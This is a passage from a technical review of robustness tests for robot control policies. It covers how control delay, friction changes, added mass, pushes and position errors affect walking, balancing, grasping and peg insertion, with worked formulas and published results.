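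For the same phase margin, a faster control loop tolerates less delay. With a phase margin of 45° at a crossover frequency of 20 radians per second, the loop tolerates only 39 ms of added delay. A policy that corrects errors quickly may therefore score higher in the nominal condition but fail at a shorter delay.

The formula assumes that the loop is already stable and has a single crossover frequency. A neural network's response also changes with the situation, so it has no single phase margin. The tester can instead lengthen the command buffer one step at a time until the motion starts to oscillate. Oscillation that grows with delay suggests that the loop has lost stability. If the hand stays steady but closes in the wrong place, the policy is probably using an outdated target.

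### The longest delay at which a body can balance

An upright body falls unless something corrects it, and beyond a certain delay no choice of gains can keep it up. *Virtual stick balancing*, a study of human balance, gives the standard model, a uniform stick of length $L$ on a moving cart. The controller responds to the stick's angle $\phi$ and angular speed, both $\tau$ seconds old:

$$\ddot\phi(t) - a\,\phi(t) = -k_p\,\phi(t-\tau) - k_d\,\dot\phi(t-\tau), \qquad a = \frac{3g}{2L}.$$

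Here $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the gains. The position gain $k_p$ must exceed $a$, or gravity overpowers the correction. It also has an upper limit, at which the stick oscillates steadily at some frequency $\omega$. Substituting such an oscillation into the equation gives

$$k_p = (a+\omega^2)\cos\omega\tau \;\approx\; a + \omega^2\left(1 - \frac{a\tau^2}{2}\right)$$

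for slow oscillations. The usable gains lie between $a$ and this limit, and there is room between them only if $a\tau^2 < 2$. The longest tolerable delay is therefore

$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{a}} = \sqrt{\frac{4L}{3g}}.$$

This comes to 369 ms for a 1 m stick and 184 ms for a 25 cm stick. Solved for length, the formula gives the shortest stick a controller can balance for a given delay. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 80 to 220 ms for the human delay in balancing a stick on a fingertip. At 220 ms, the shortest stick is 36 cm.

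A policy that receives only the current angle and speed therefore cannot balance a 25 cm pole with a 200 ms delay, so a score of zero on that test is not evidence of poor training. Delays just below the limit are still nearly impossible to handle, because the range of workable gains shrinks to nothing as the delay approaches the limit, and a little noise makes the pole fall. A humanoid 1.3 m tall, treated as a uniform stick, has a limit of 420 ms, well above the delays of 20 to 80 ms that Chen and colleagues applied to one, though limited motor torque and small feet lower the true limit.

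The formula need not apply to a policy that remembers its recent commands, because such a policy can predict where the body will be when the next command takes effect. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compares simulations of plain delayed feedback and this kind of predictive feedback with recordings of people balancing a 90 cm stick. Prediction becomes harder as the delay grows because small errors have more time to grow. At a delay of $\tau_{\max}$, the unstable part of any error grows by a factor of $e^{\sqrt 2}$, or about four, before a correction can arrive.

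### Delay and action chunks

A policy that predicts action chunks can run synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its current chunk and then stops while the network computes the next one. Asynchronous execution lets the robot continue with the current chunk during this computation, so it has to stop only if computing takes longer than the remaining commands last.

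*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average age of the observation behind a command. Let $n$ be the execution horizon and $d$ the inference time in control steps. The average age is $(n-1)/2 + d$ steps whether the robot waits during inference or keeps moving and requests each chunk as late as possible. If the network starts a new computation as soon as it finishes the last, the average age is $(3d-1)/2$ steps. The table applies these formulas to 20 commands a second and $n=5$.

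| Execution | Observation age, 50 ms inference | Observation age, 200 ms inference | Pause between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 150 ms | 300 ms | 50 or 200 ms |
| Asynchronous, latest possible request | 150 ms | 300 ms | None |
| Asynchronous, continuous requests | 50 ms | 275 ms | None |

The first two rows differ only in the pauses, so comparing them shows whether failures on a task come from old observations or from stopping. Wen and colleagues tested this on LIBERO tasks with the target moving at up to 0.2 m/s. With a basket moving at 0.1 m/s and 200 ms of inference time, $\pi_{0.5}$ dropped a package into the basket in 48.5% of episodes when the arm paused for inference and 81.5% when it kept moving. The pauses caused most of the failures because they slowed the arm's approach by 34%, and it fell behind the basket.

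A bowl set on a moving plate has to land within a zone about 3 cm wide, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. With synchronous execution, a 100 ms delay cut success on this task from 71.5% to 40.5%. Picking a bowl off a moving cabinet requires less precision, and the same delay cut success from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points on all four tasks.

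Delay has much the same effect as a faster target. For each policy and task, Wen and colleagues fit a factor $\lambda$ by which the target would have to speed up, without delay, to cause the same loss:

$$\lambda = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{\bar s - \bar s_0}{\bar s_0} + \beta\,\frac{I}{n}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average observation age, $\bar s_0$ its value without delay, and $I$ the number of steps spent waiting per chunk. For $\pi_{0.5}$ setting down the bowl, $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.32$. A synchronous delay of 100 ms doubles the observation age from two steps to four and adds two waiting steps, so $\lambda = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 \times 0.4 \approx 1.46$. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s without delay. Across tasks and execution methods, predictions for delays left out of the fit had a typical error of 5.7 points.

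Two details of their set-up are worth copying. They extended each episode's time limit by the number of waiting steps, so that a slow policy did not fail just because it ran out of time. They also tested each policy on almost motionless targets placed along the path of motion. On the bowl-and-plate task, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 56% of these episodes, compared with about 97% on LIBERO's original layouts. Without this control, a tester could mistake the model's difficulty with new positions for sensitivity to delay.

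As with execution errors, it matters when the delay occurs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *ChunkTrust* that a robot can run open loop for longer while approaching an object than while touching it.

### Real-time chunking and the Kinetix tasks

Asynchronous execution can make the arm jerk when the robot switches chunks midway, for example if the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking (RTC), fixes the commands that the robot will carry out during inference and has the network fill in the rest of the new chunk to match them. Later commands follow the old plan more loosely, so the policy can still respond to new information.

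Black and colleagues tested RTC on 12 tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator. They considered the usual simulated benchmarks unsuitable for testing delay because the scenes barely move by themselves, and a policy can execute long action chunks and still score almost perfectly. The Kinetix tasks involve throwing, catching and balancing, and the policies command forces instead of positions, so a robot cannot simply hold still while it computes. They also added Gaussian noise to the commands to make a plan drift from its intended course unless feedback corrects it.

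The original study of real-time chunking (RTC) tested delays of 0 to 4 steps on chunks of 8 commands, with 2,048 episodes for each data point. RTC tolerated delay better than the alternatives, and its advantage grew as the delay increased. Averaging the overlapping chunks did badly even with no delay, because the average of two good plans can be a bad plan. *RAPAC-DP* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) later replicated the test and reported that RTC succeeded in about 62% of episodes at a delay of four steps, compared with 19% for a policy that simply started each new chunk late.

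On real two-armed robots, Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 ms to the existing delay in tasks such as lighting a candle and folding shirts. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. As delay increased, throughput fell steadily with synchronous execution but did not fall with real-time chunking (RTC). Chunk averaging made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger their protective stop.

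Other researchers have used the same tasks to test ways of coping with delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the policy to continue from commands already under way, which works better than the original RTC at delays of two steps or more. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) corrects each command using the newest observation. At a delay of four steps, this method's success rate was nearly 35% higher than with plain asynchronous execution.

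*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 96.2% success on ten of the tasks with a four-step delay, compared with 81.4% for a different learner with no delay. The delay applied only to the large network. A small network adjusted each command without delay, so feedback still reached the motors immediately. The result therefore does not show how well the robot would perform if its camera images arrived late.

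### Still and moving objects on a physical robot

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of handling delay in 450 trials on a real arm, which had to put a cube, a plastic eggplant or a cube moving on a conveyor belt into a basket. One controller waited for each chunk of commands, with only the system's natural delay. The other two, RTC and the researchers' own RAPAC-DP, kept the arm moving, with the total delay raised to 200 or 450 ms. RAPAC-DP receives the list of pending commands and predicts a chunk that starts when those commands end. Each success rate is based on 30 trials.

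| Controller | Delay | Still cube (%) | Still eggplant (%) | Moving cube (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Natural | 63.3 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| RTC | 200 ms | 56.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| RAPAC-DP | 200 ms | 73.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| RTC | 450 ms | 16.7 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| RAPAC-DP | 450 ms | 56.7 | 53.3 | 70.0 |

At a 200 ms delay, the waiting controller did about as well as the others on still objects, but it never caught the moving cube. It would have passed a test that used only the still cube and the eggplant. The Motubrain Team found a similar contrast on another robot in *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), though with only five trials per task. A waiting controller scored 20 out of 100 at picking objects off a conveyor, but 72.5 and 96 on two tasks with still objects. Continuous movement alone was not enough, since an asynchronous controller that switched abruptly between chunks also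 scored 20 on the conveyor.

The successful controllers may not have been tracking the moving cube. Wang and colleagues kept the conveyor's speed and the cube's starting position constant, so a memorised motion started at the right moment might also have worked. Under a 450 ms delay, RTC even did better on the moving cube than on the still one, whose position varied. A timed replay of a fixed motion would have shown whether tracking was necessary. The comparison at 450 ms also favours RAPAC-DP, because its training included delays of up to seven steps, the same as in the test, while RTC used the original policy.

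None of these trials tested jitter directly. In RAPAC-DP, the robot holds a chunk that arrives early until a scheduled step, so the delay is constant unless the chunk is late. The Motubrain Team reports that overestimating the delay does little harm, but underestimating it makes the robot jump to the wrong part of the chunk. Their controller assumed the median delay, so up to half of its queries could be late. A jitter test should draw from the full range of measured delays, including the rare slow ones, because a test with a constant delay of the same average would not reveal these jumps.

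### Delay as missing information

Delay can hurt a robot's performance even in a still scene, because the robot itself has moved since its last observation. Jiang and colleagues isolated this effect on LIBERO by giving $\pi_{0.5}$ information that a real robot could not have. At each query, they replaced the old camera image, the old robot state or both with those from the moment when the new chunk would start. The table gives success rates in percent. At LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second, the delays range from a quarter of a second to one second.

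| Image | Robot state | Chunk starts at | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | First command | 46.9 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| Old | Old | First command not yet out of date | 89.5 | 82.7 | 68.3 |
| Execution-time | Old | First command | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Execution-time | Execution-time | First command | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Predicted | Predicted | First command | 94.2 | 92.4 | 88.5 |

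When both inputs came from the time of execution, the loss disappeared at every delay. The smaller model, SmolVLA, also showed no loss, staying at 77.6%. This partly follows from the setup, since each chunk then starts from exactly the inputs a policy without delay would have received. But it shows that the whole loss comes from outdated information rather than from computing and moving at the same time.

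The new image alone was almost enough for $\pi_{0.5}$. SmolVLA depends more on its robot state and reached only 16.4% at 20 steps with a new image and an old state. A test that delays only the camera would therefore not show how an old state affects SmolVLA.

The first two rows differ only in where the chunk starts. At a delay of 10 steps, skipping the commands whose time has passed raises the success rate from 11.7% to 82.7%. Researchers call both versions "naive asynchronous" execution. Wang and colleagues use the first as their baseline and Jiang and colleagues use the second, so their baseline scores are not comparable.

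FutureRTC, the method in the last row, predicts the missing image and state from the old ones and the commands already under way. This works well on LIBERO, where the robot causes nearly all the movement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle when other agents move things, because the robot's commands are then of little use for predicting the scene. *SAVE-WAM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead checks pending commands against newer observations and discards those that no longer fit. On a simulated task of hanging up a mug, this raised the success rate of an asynchronous policy from 2% to 42%.

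### When delay discriminates

Delay tests are poor at detecting a policy that replays memorised motion in a still scene. Sensing delay and inference time do not affect the replay, and command delay only makes it start later. A policy that uses feedback may lose part of its score, so the discrimination $D$ is zero or negative. However, if a policy's score drops under sensing delay, it was using the delayed sensor.

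$D$ can be positive when the object moves on a fixed schedule, because a replay can then succeed in the nominal condition. At a conveyor speed of 0.1 m/s, a command delay of 200 ms makes a replayed grasp close 2 cm behind the object, but a policy that tracks the object and aims ahead of it can still succeed. If the object's speed also varies between episodes, the replay fails even without delay and cannot serve as a baseline.

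Delay is better at separating fast feedback from slow feedback, provided something moves or falls while the policy computes. A moving target should travel about as far during the delay as the error the task tolerates, as with the plate, which moves 2 cm in a 3 cm zone. For a balancing body, the delay should be a substantial fraction of $\tau_{\max}$ but clearly below it. Longer delays shrink the differences between policies. When Yin and colleagues added 150 ms to every policy's own inference time, no policy succeeded in more than 35% of episodes, and the leading policy's advantage over PUMA fell from 20.8 points to 3.0.

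## Testing friction, load and pushes

A walking robot needs the ground to push back on its feet, and a gripper needs friction to hold an object. Testers change these forces by making a surface more or less slippery, adding weight, or pushing the robot. Small changes often have no visible effect, but changes past a certain size make the robot fall or drop the object.

### When a foot slips

Coulomb's law of friction states that a surface can resist sliding only up to a limit, which is proportional to how hard the two surfaces press together. If the ground pushes up on a foot with force $f_z$, and the sideways force has components $f_x$ and $f_y$, the foot stays in place as long as

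$$\sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2} \le \mu f_z,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this condition form a cone around the vertical, the friction cone. At $\mu = 0.5$ the total force can lean up to 27° from the vertical before the foot slips, and at $\mu = 0.1$ less than 6°.

Suppose a two-legged robot plants its foot 17 cm ahead of its hip on a 60 cm leg, and the ground pushes back along the leg. The horizontal force is then about 0.30 times the vertical force. If the vertical force is 350 N, the foot needs 103 N of friction to avoid slipping.

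| Friction coefficient | Largest friction force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 350 N | The foot holds |
| 0.6 | 210 N | The foot holds |
| 0.35 | 123 N | The foot holds |
| 0.25 | 88 N | The foot slides |
| 0.1 | 35 N | The foot slides |

A replayed gait slips when the friction coefficient falls below about 0.30. Lowering the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.35 removes almost two thirds of the available friction without changing the motion, but lowering it by another 0.1 makes the foot slide. A policy that detects the slip can take shorter steps. With the foot only 10 cm ahead of the hip, the horizontal force is 0.17 times the vertical force, so the robot can walk at a coefficient of 0.2. A test at 0.2 would therefore distinguish the two controllers, whereas both would walk at 0.5 and both would slip at 0.1.

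The success rate over many episodes usually falls more gradually than this, because step length and speed vary, so the threshold differs between episodes. A foot can also slide a few centimetres and grip again without the robot falling. The tester can estimate the threshold in advance by logging the ratio of horizontal to vertical force at each foot in the nominal condition. The highest ratio is roughly the friction coefficient at which slipping begins.

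### Choosing the surface

If friction stays the same throughout an episode, a policy with memory can adopt a cautious gait after its first few steps. A change midway is harder because the robot meets the slippery surface at full speed. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes such a test, in which a four-legged robot walked onto plexiglass plates covered in soapy water. The robot recovered from several slips, once after a knee hit the ground, but the paper gives no trial counts.

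Friction can also vary across a surface. Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation*, built a controller that estimates friction from camera images and limits its sideways forces accordingly. In 1,000 simulated episodes, a four-legged robot walked on one material at a time, with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.0. On hardware, the robot walked from rubber onto an oiled whiteboard and back onto rubber. A controller that assumed fixed friction slipped and failed on this course. A tester could give this kind of friction-aware controller the true coefficient and use it as a reference to check whether the perturbed task is possible at all.

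Testers usually lower friction, but higher friction can also make a robot walk worse. Gu, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *When to Waddle*, built a 54 cm biped whose legs and hips follow fixed sine waves. Only the sideways tilt of the torso uses feedback. They ran 10 to 20 trials of each of four versions on slippery plastic ($\mu = 0.12$) and on rubber ($\mu = 0.45$). All four walked more slowly on rubber. The fastest version on plastic, which carried its weight high and leaned over the supporting leg, slowed from 0.261 to 0.043 m/s. Gu and colleagues suggest that a little sliding lets the feet accommodate a motion that does not quite fit the ground. They tuned the gaits by hand, which may explain part of the difference. A robot with open-loop legs walked well at a coefficient of 0.12, so walking on a slippery floor is not in itself evidence that the legs use feedback.

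The friction coefficient is only one property of a surface. *Around the World* (2026) reports how accurately a 270 g four-legged robot held its commanded speed on fibreboard, polycarbonate, artificial turf and rubber, with coefficients of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. With rounded feet, the errors were 0.041, 0.065, 0.060 and 0.064 m/s respectively, so the error was smallest on fibreboard, the most slippery surface. However, each figure comes from only three trials, and turf differs from fibreboard in softness and texture as well as friction. Improvised floors can also differ from ordinary ones in more than friction. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a test on oil-coated plastic film laid over foam padding, with the robot's feet wrapped in plastic. That floor was probably softer than an ordinary one as well as more slippery.

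Many test ranges are guesses. *QuadVerse* (2026) describes a way to refine guessed friction coefficients. The researchers use a language model to get an initial value for each type of terrain, then adjust the values for slippery regions until a simulated replay matches the real robot's motion. A simpler method is to drag a weighted foot across the surface with a spring scale and divide the pull by the weight.

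*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a walking policy trained at a friction coefficient of 1.0 with one trained on values from 0.6 to 1.0. In tests with a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on a wet vinyl sheet, the fixed-friction policy fell in 3 of 10 trials and the other in none. This is weak evidence, because if the policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen to the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. Without a measured coefficient for the sheet, it is also unclear whether the surface lay within the second policy's training range. The tests alternated the two policies, which was a good precaution because a wet sheet changes as the robot walks on it. On carpet, the policies performed about the same.

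Naik and colleagues also had the robot walk across the side of a slope, which is another way to increase the friction it needs. Just standing on a slope of angle $\theta$ requires a friction coefficient of at least $\tan\theta$, or 0.36 at 20°. A policy trained without randomisation fell in 9 of 10 trials. One trained on slopes either crossed or stopped partway without falling, so a score based only on falls would have counted the stops as successes.

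### The same coefficient in different simulators

Two simulators can give different results at the same nominal friction coefficient because they combine the coefficients of the two surfaces in contact differently. By default, MuJoCo uses the larger coefficient, PhysX averages them, and Bullet multiplies them. Suppose the robot's feet have a coefficient of 1.0 and the tester lowers the floor's from 1.0 to 0.3. The effective coefficient drops to 0.65 in PhysX and 0.3 in Bullet, but stays at 1.0 in MuJoCo.

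The shape of the friction limit also matters, because some software replaces the round cone with a pyramid, which is easier to compute. The walking controller in *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Kamohara, Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits $|f_x|$ and $|f_y|$ separately to $\mu f_z$, so a diagonal force can reach $\sqrt2\,\mu f_z$, 41% more than the cone allows. MuJoCo's default pyramid fits inside the cone and allows 29% less than the cone along the diagonals. At a nominal coefficient of 0.3, the largest diagonal force is 0.42 times the vertical force with the outer pyramid, 0.30 with the cone and 0.21 with the inner pyramid. A gait that pushes diagonally with 0.25 times the vertical force would slip only with the inner pyramid.

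MuJoCo's contacts are also slightly soft, so a foot can creep while the force is still below the friction limit. The tester can check how a simulator behaves by placing a block made of the foot's material on the floor, pulling it in several directions with increasing force, and noting when it starts to slide.

### Friction between fingertips and piano keys

*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark by Xu, Yang and colleagues, tests simulated robot hands that play the piano. Testers can add Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift to the friction coefficient between fingertips and keys. The three severity levels, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, set the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, the half-width of the uniform range or the size of the shift. The random changes can last a whole episode or vary at every step.

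Xu and colleagues found that friction and gravity generally had less effect than errors in the commands or in the hands' starting positions. This is plausible because a finger presses a key mostly straight down and needs little sideways grip. If the nominal friction coefficient is near 1, MuJoCo's default, a change of 0.15 would leave the finger far from slipping. The ranking would probably be different for a task such as turning a knob.

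The comparison uses reward, which doesn't always reflect mistakes in the music. In a separate experiment with sensor noise, reward barely changed, but F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing notes, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The small effect of friction on reward therefore doesn't show that the hands played equally well.

### Added mass

Adding weight to a walking robot hardly changes the friction coefficient at which its feet slip, because for the same motion its downward and sideways forces on the ground grow in the same proportion. A gripper that squeezes with a fixed force, however, needs a higher coefficient to hold a heavier object. Two fingers pressing with 10 N each need a coefficient of 0.25 to hold 0.5 kg, and 0.39 to hold 0.8 kg.

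For a legged robot, added mass instead increases the load on the motors and shifts the centre of mass. If a 35 kg robot holds 2 kg at a distance of 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre is 2.2 cm further forward. If its feet reach 10 cm ahead of the original centre, the robot loses more than a fifth of its margin against a push from behind and gains margin against one from the front. A report should therefore say where the tester attached the weight. The heavy payload in RoboStress tested the joints' ability to hold up a load rather than the effect of a shifted centre of mass.

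Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, increased the upper-body mass of a simulated Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid, by 25%. The policy's recovery rate from 150 N pushes fell from 93.5% to 75.5%, even though the same push changes a heavier robot's speed by less. Likely causes are the higher centre of mass and joints that sag under the extra weight.

### Measuring a push

The force of a push alone doesn't determine its effect, because 200 N for a hundredth of a second moves a robot much less than 200 N for a fifth of a second. The impulse $J$ combines force and duration, and dividing it by the robot's mass $m$ gives the change in speed:

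$$J = F\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{J}{m}.$$

Chen and colleagues push a simulated one-legged hopper with 119 N for ten time steps of 8 ms each. The same impulse, $119 \times 0.08 \approx 9.5$ N·s, would change the speed of a 15 kg Go2 by 0.63 m/s, that of a 35 kg G1 by 0.27 m/s, and that of a 70 kg humanoid by 0.14 m/s. A tester can give all three robots an equivalent push by fixing the speed change and calculating the force for each.

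Some simulators apply a push by changing the robot's speed directly. Chen and colleagues use speed changes of 1 m/s on the G1, which correspond to 35 N·s, nearly four times the impulse on the hopper. The table compares these with four other tests. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Bracing for Impact*, push a simulated humanoid that can steady itself against a wall while walking. *Booster Lab* (2026) tests a real humanoid by hitting it with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Hold Before You Step*, push a simulated G1 while it is standing. The last column shows what each impulse would do to a 35 kg robot.

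| Test | Push | Impulse (N·s) | Speed change at 35 kg (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, weakest and strongest | 50 to 300 N for 100 ms | 5 to 30 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues, hopper | 119 N for 80 ms | 9.5 | 0.27 |
| Kim and colleagues | 50 to 80 N for 200 ms | 10 to 16 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 N for 200 ms | 20 | 0.57 |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 | Direct change of speed | 35 | 1.0 |
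| *Booster Lab* | 10 kg ball | Up to about 50 | Up to 1.4 |

Every push in Liu's test had a larger impulse than any push in training, even though the forces overlapped (50 to 200 N in training and 50 to 300 N in the test). Each training push lasted only one 20 ms control step, so the largest training impulse was 4 N·s, while the smallest test impulse was 5 N·s.

Duration still matters when the impulse is the same, because a robot can start correcting before a longer push ends. Kim and colleagues calculate this for a standing robot, modelled as an inverted pendulum. By shifting its weight, the robot can move the point where the ground supports it up to a distance $b$ from the centre of its stance. If it begins to respond after a time $L$, the largest constant force of duration $T$ that it can withstand without stepping is

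$$F_{\max} = \frac{b\,m\,\omega^2}{1-e^{-\omega T}}\; e^{-\omega L}.$$

Here $\omega$ describes how quickly the robot tips, and is 3.79 per second for the G1. For a very short push and an immediate response, the limit is $\Delta v = \omega b$, or 0.38 m/s if $b$ is 10 cm. If the push lasts 200 ms, the robot can absorb about 43% more impulse than it can from an instantaneous push. Each 10 ms of response delay lowers the limit by 3.7%, and the initial loss in simulation closely matched this prediction. A report should therefore give force, duration and robot mass separately.

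### Applying pushes to a real robot

A pendulum gives a repeatable push. In the RoboCup humanoid competition, it strikes robots at the height of their centre of mass while they walk on the spot. *RoboCup 2022 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2023) describes a ranking based on the pendulum's weight and how far back the judges pull it, divided by the robot's mass. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) reports that the 2023 winner withstood a 5 kg pendulum released from 90 cm away. The ranking score works for robots on the same rig, but it cannot be compared between laboratories because the speed at impact also depends on the pendulum's length.

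The impulse is better calculated from the pendulum's speed both just before and just after impact, because it depends on how the ball moves afterwards. *Booster Lab* estimates about 50 N·s, which is the momentum of a 10 kg ball that has dropped 1.3 m and reached about 5 m/s. The robot would receive all of that only if the ball stopped on impact. If the two moved off together, a 30 kg robot would receive about 38 N·s, and if the ball bounced back, the robot would receive more than 50 N·s.

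When a person pushes the robot by hand, a load cell between the hand and the robot can record the force. Without a load cell, the tester can use the robot's motion to check that the pushes were similar. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) compares how quickly the robot's balance error grew at the moment of each push, and the average differed by less than 5% between the two control methods tested.

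Very light robots are hard to push consistently, so a tester can drop them instead. The robot in *Around the World* was dropped from 20 to 30 cm and landed at 2.0 to 2.4 m/s, a speed that does not depend on its mass. It was walking again within five seconds in 24 of 30 trials. The six failures included a motor shutting off, a battery contact coming loose and a drive belt slipping, so the failure rate measures the hardware's durability as well as the policy.

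### Direction and timing

A standing robot can usually withstand a stronger push from the side than from the front or back, because its feet are apart. For the G1, Kim and colleagues put the limit for standing without a step at about 70 N sideways and 50 N forwards or backwards. Testing only sideways pushes would overstate the robot's stability.

For a walking robot, the timing of a push also matters, because only one foot is on the ground for part of each stride. A robot pushed towards its raised leg can put that foot down further out, but if it is pushed the other way, the raised leg has to cross in front of the standing one. A push at a fixed time after the start can hit the same point in the gait in every episode, and a policy trained with that schedule could learn to brace for it. The tester should vary the timing and record which feet were on the ground. Eight directions and four points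 in the gait give 32 combinations, so even 200 episodes provide only about six of each, which is enough to estimate an overall rate but not to find the weakest combination.

### Results on the Unitree G1

Liu ran 200 simulated episodes at each force, with pushes from eight directions. The policy recovered every time at 50 and 100 N, in 85% of episodes at 150 N, in 79% at 200 N, and in 68% at both 250 and 300 N. Smaller differences in the paper are hard to trust, because the success rate at 150 N with unchanged physics was 85.0% in this experiment but 93.5% in the one that also tested changed physics. In that second experiment, reducing friction to 0.3 lowered the rate by only two points, which could easily be chance, while combining low friction, delay and extra mass raised it to 99%. Liu attributes this increase to the policy inferring the changed physics from its recent observations, but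 an undetected difference in the set-up seems at least as likely.

Kim and colleagues compared two controllers in 80 matched simulated runs, each with one or more pushes of 50 to 80 N. The first controller tries to stay in place before it steps, and the second responds by stepping. The first failed in 15 runs and the second in 18, so counting failures would barely distinguish them. But the first recovered without stepping in 30 runs, and the second never did. After weaker pushes that both survived, the first ended a median of 1 mm from where it had started, compared with 62 mm for the second, a difference that matters for a robot working at a bench. The first controller's advantage was limited to single pushes. In the 24 runs with successive pushes, neither controller stayed in place throughout, and the second recovered slightly more often, in 17 runs compared with 15.

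Kim and colleagues disabled stepping on the real G1 robot and pushed it sideways by hand through a load cell. In each series, they pushed harder each time until the robot failed to hold its position. They ran 12 series with the stay-in-place response on and 12 with it off. With the response on, the median of the strongest push withstood in each series was 69 N. With it off, the robot withstood none of the pushes. Between 40 and 80 N, the robot held its position in 42 of 49 pushes with the response and in none of 6 without it. Only 6 pushes without the response fell in this range because most of those series ended before reaching 40 N, so the median over whole series is the better comparison.

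A robot free to step might have recovered from these failures, so they were not necessarily falls. The hand pushes varied too much to confirm on hardware how much each 10 ms of delay reduces performance, so Kim and colleagues recommend a mechanical pusher for that test.

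## Testing position errors in tasks with contact

A robot can pick up an apple with a position estimate that is off by 3 mm, but the same error can keep a peg from entering its hole. Testers introduce position errors in two ways. In a displaced-object test, they move the hole and let the policy see its new position, to check whether it can steer there. In a wrong-estimate test, they give the policy a false position for the hole, to check whether it can recover, usually by touch.

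### Displaced objects and wrong estimates

*On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) describes a displaced-object test for camera-guided policies. A simulated robot must push a square peg halfway into a hole that may lie up to 5 cm from its central position along each axis. This requires the same ability as the displacement tests in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, but the final movement must be much more accurate. The contact surfaces are largely hidden from view during insertion, so the last few millimetres may depend on touch even if the camera is accurate.

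In *ContactKernels*, Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) tested peg insertion in simulation by giving a controller the wrong hole position. At each step, the controller simulates 16 candidate motions and favours the best. The standard version succeeded in 13.5% of insertions, averaged over three peg shapes and a range of position errors. Another version uses a force sensor to estimate where the peg is touching, then concentrates its candidate motions on directions that lead away from the obstruction. It succeeded in 65.6%. Both versions received the same false positions, so the improvement came from using the contact forces.

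A tester can also move the hole and leave the estimate at the old position. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Replayed insertion | Policy that trusts the estimate | Policy that also corrects by touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole moves, estimate follows | Misses | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Hole stays, estimate moves | Succeeds | Misses | Can succeed |
| Hole moves, estimate stays | Misses | Misses | Can succeed |

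The last two arrangements are the same task for a policy that receives its position only relative to the estimate, so the tester can choose the last one, which also prevents a policy from succeeding by replay.

Some systems measure the hole's position again after the tester has moved it. In *Touch2Insert* (2026), the initial position is wrong by up to 4 mm on each axis, but the robot presses a tactile sensor against the hole and re-estimates its position before inserting. The test therefore measures the accuracy of the new estimate more than the robot's ability to search for the hole. Nearly all insertions of audio and Lightning connectors succeeded, but fewer did with the tighter USB-C connector.

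### Why insertion is sensitive

Whitney (2004), in *Rigid Part Mating*, divides an insertion into phases. The peg approaches, slides down the chamfer (the sloped edge around the hole) if there is one, touches one side of the hole and then usually touches both. Let $D$ now stand for the diameter of the hole and $d$ for that of the peg. The clearance is $D-d$, and Whitney's clearance ratio is

$$c = \frac{D-d}{D}.$$

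An upright peg of diameter $d$ enters a hole of diameter $D$ without a chamfer only if the peg's centre is within $(D-d)/2$ of the hole's centre. A chamfer of width $W$ increases this margin to $W + (D-d)/2$, so a 1 mm chamfer can matter far more than the clearance. A test report should include the chamfer width.

A peg can still get stuck after it enters the hole. If it tilts by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians), it touches both sides of the hole at a depth of about $cD/\theta$, where $D$ is the hole diameter and $c$ is the clearance divided by $D$. The peg can wedge if $\theta > c/\mu$ at that moment, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Friction then holds it between the two contact points, and pushing harder doesn't free it. For a 12 mm hole with $\mu = 0.3$, the critical tilt is 1.6° with a clearance of 0.1 mm and only 0.3° with 0.02 mm. Jamming happens when the robot pushes in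 the wrong direction, and changing the direction of the force can release the peg.

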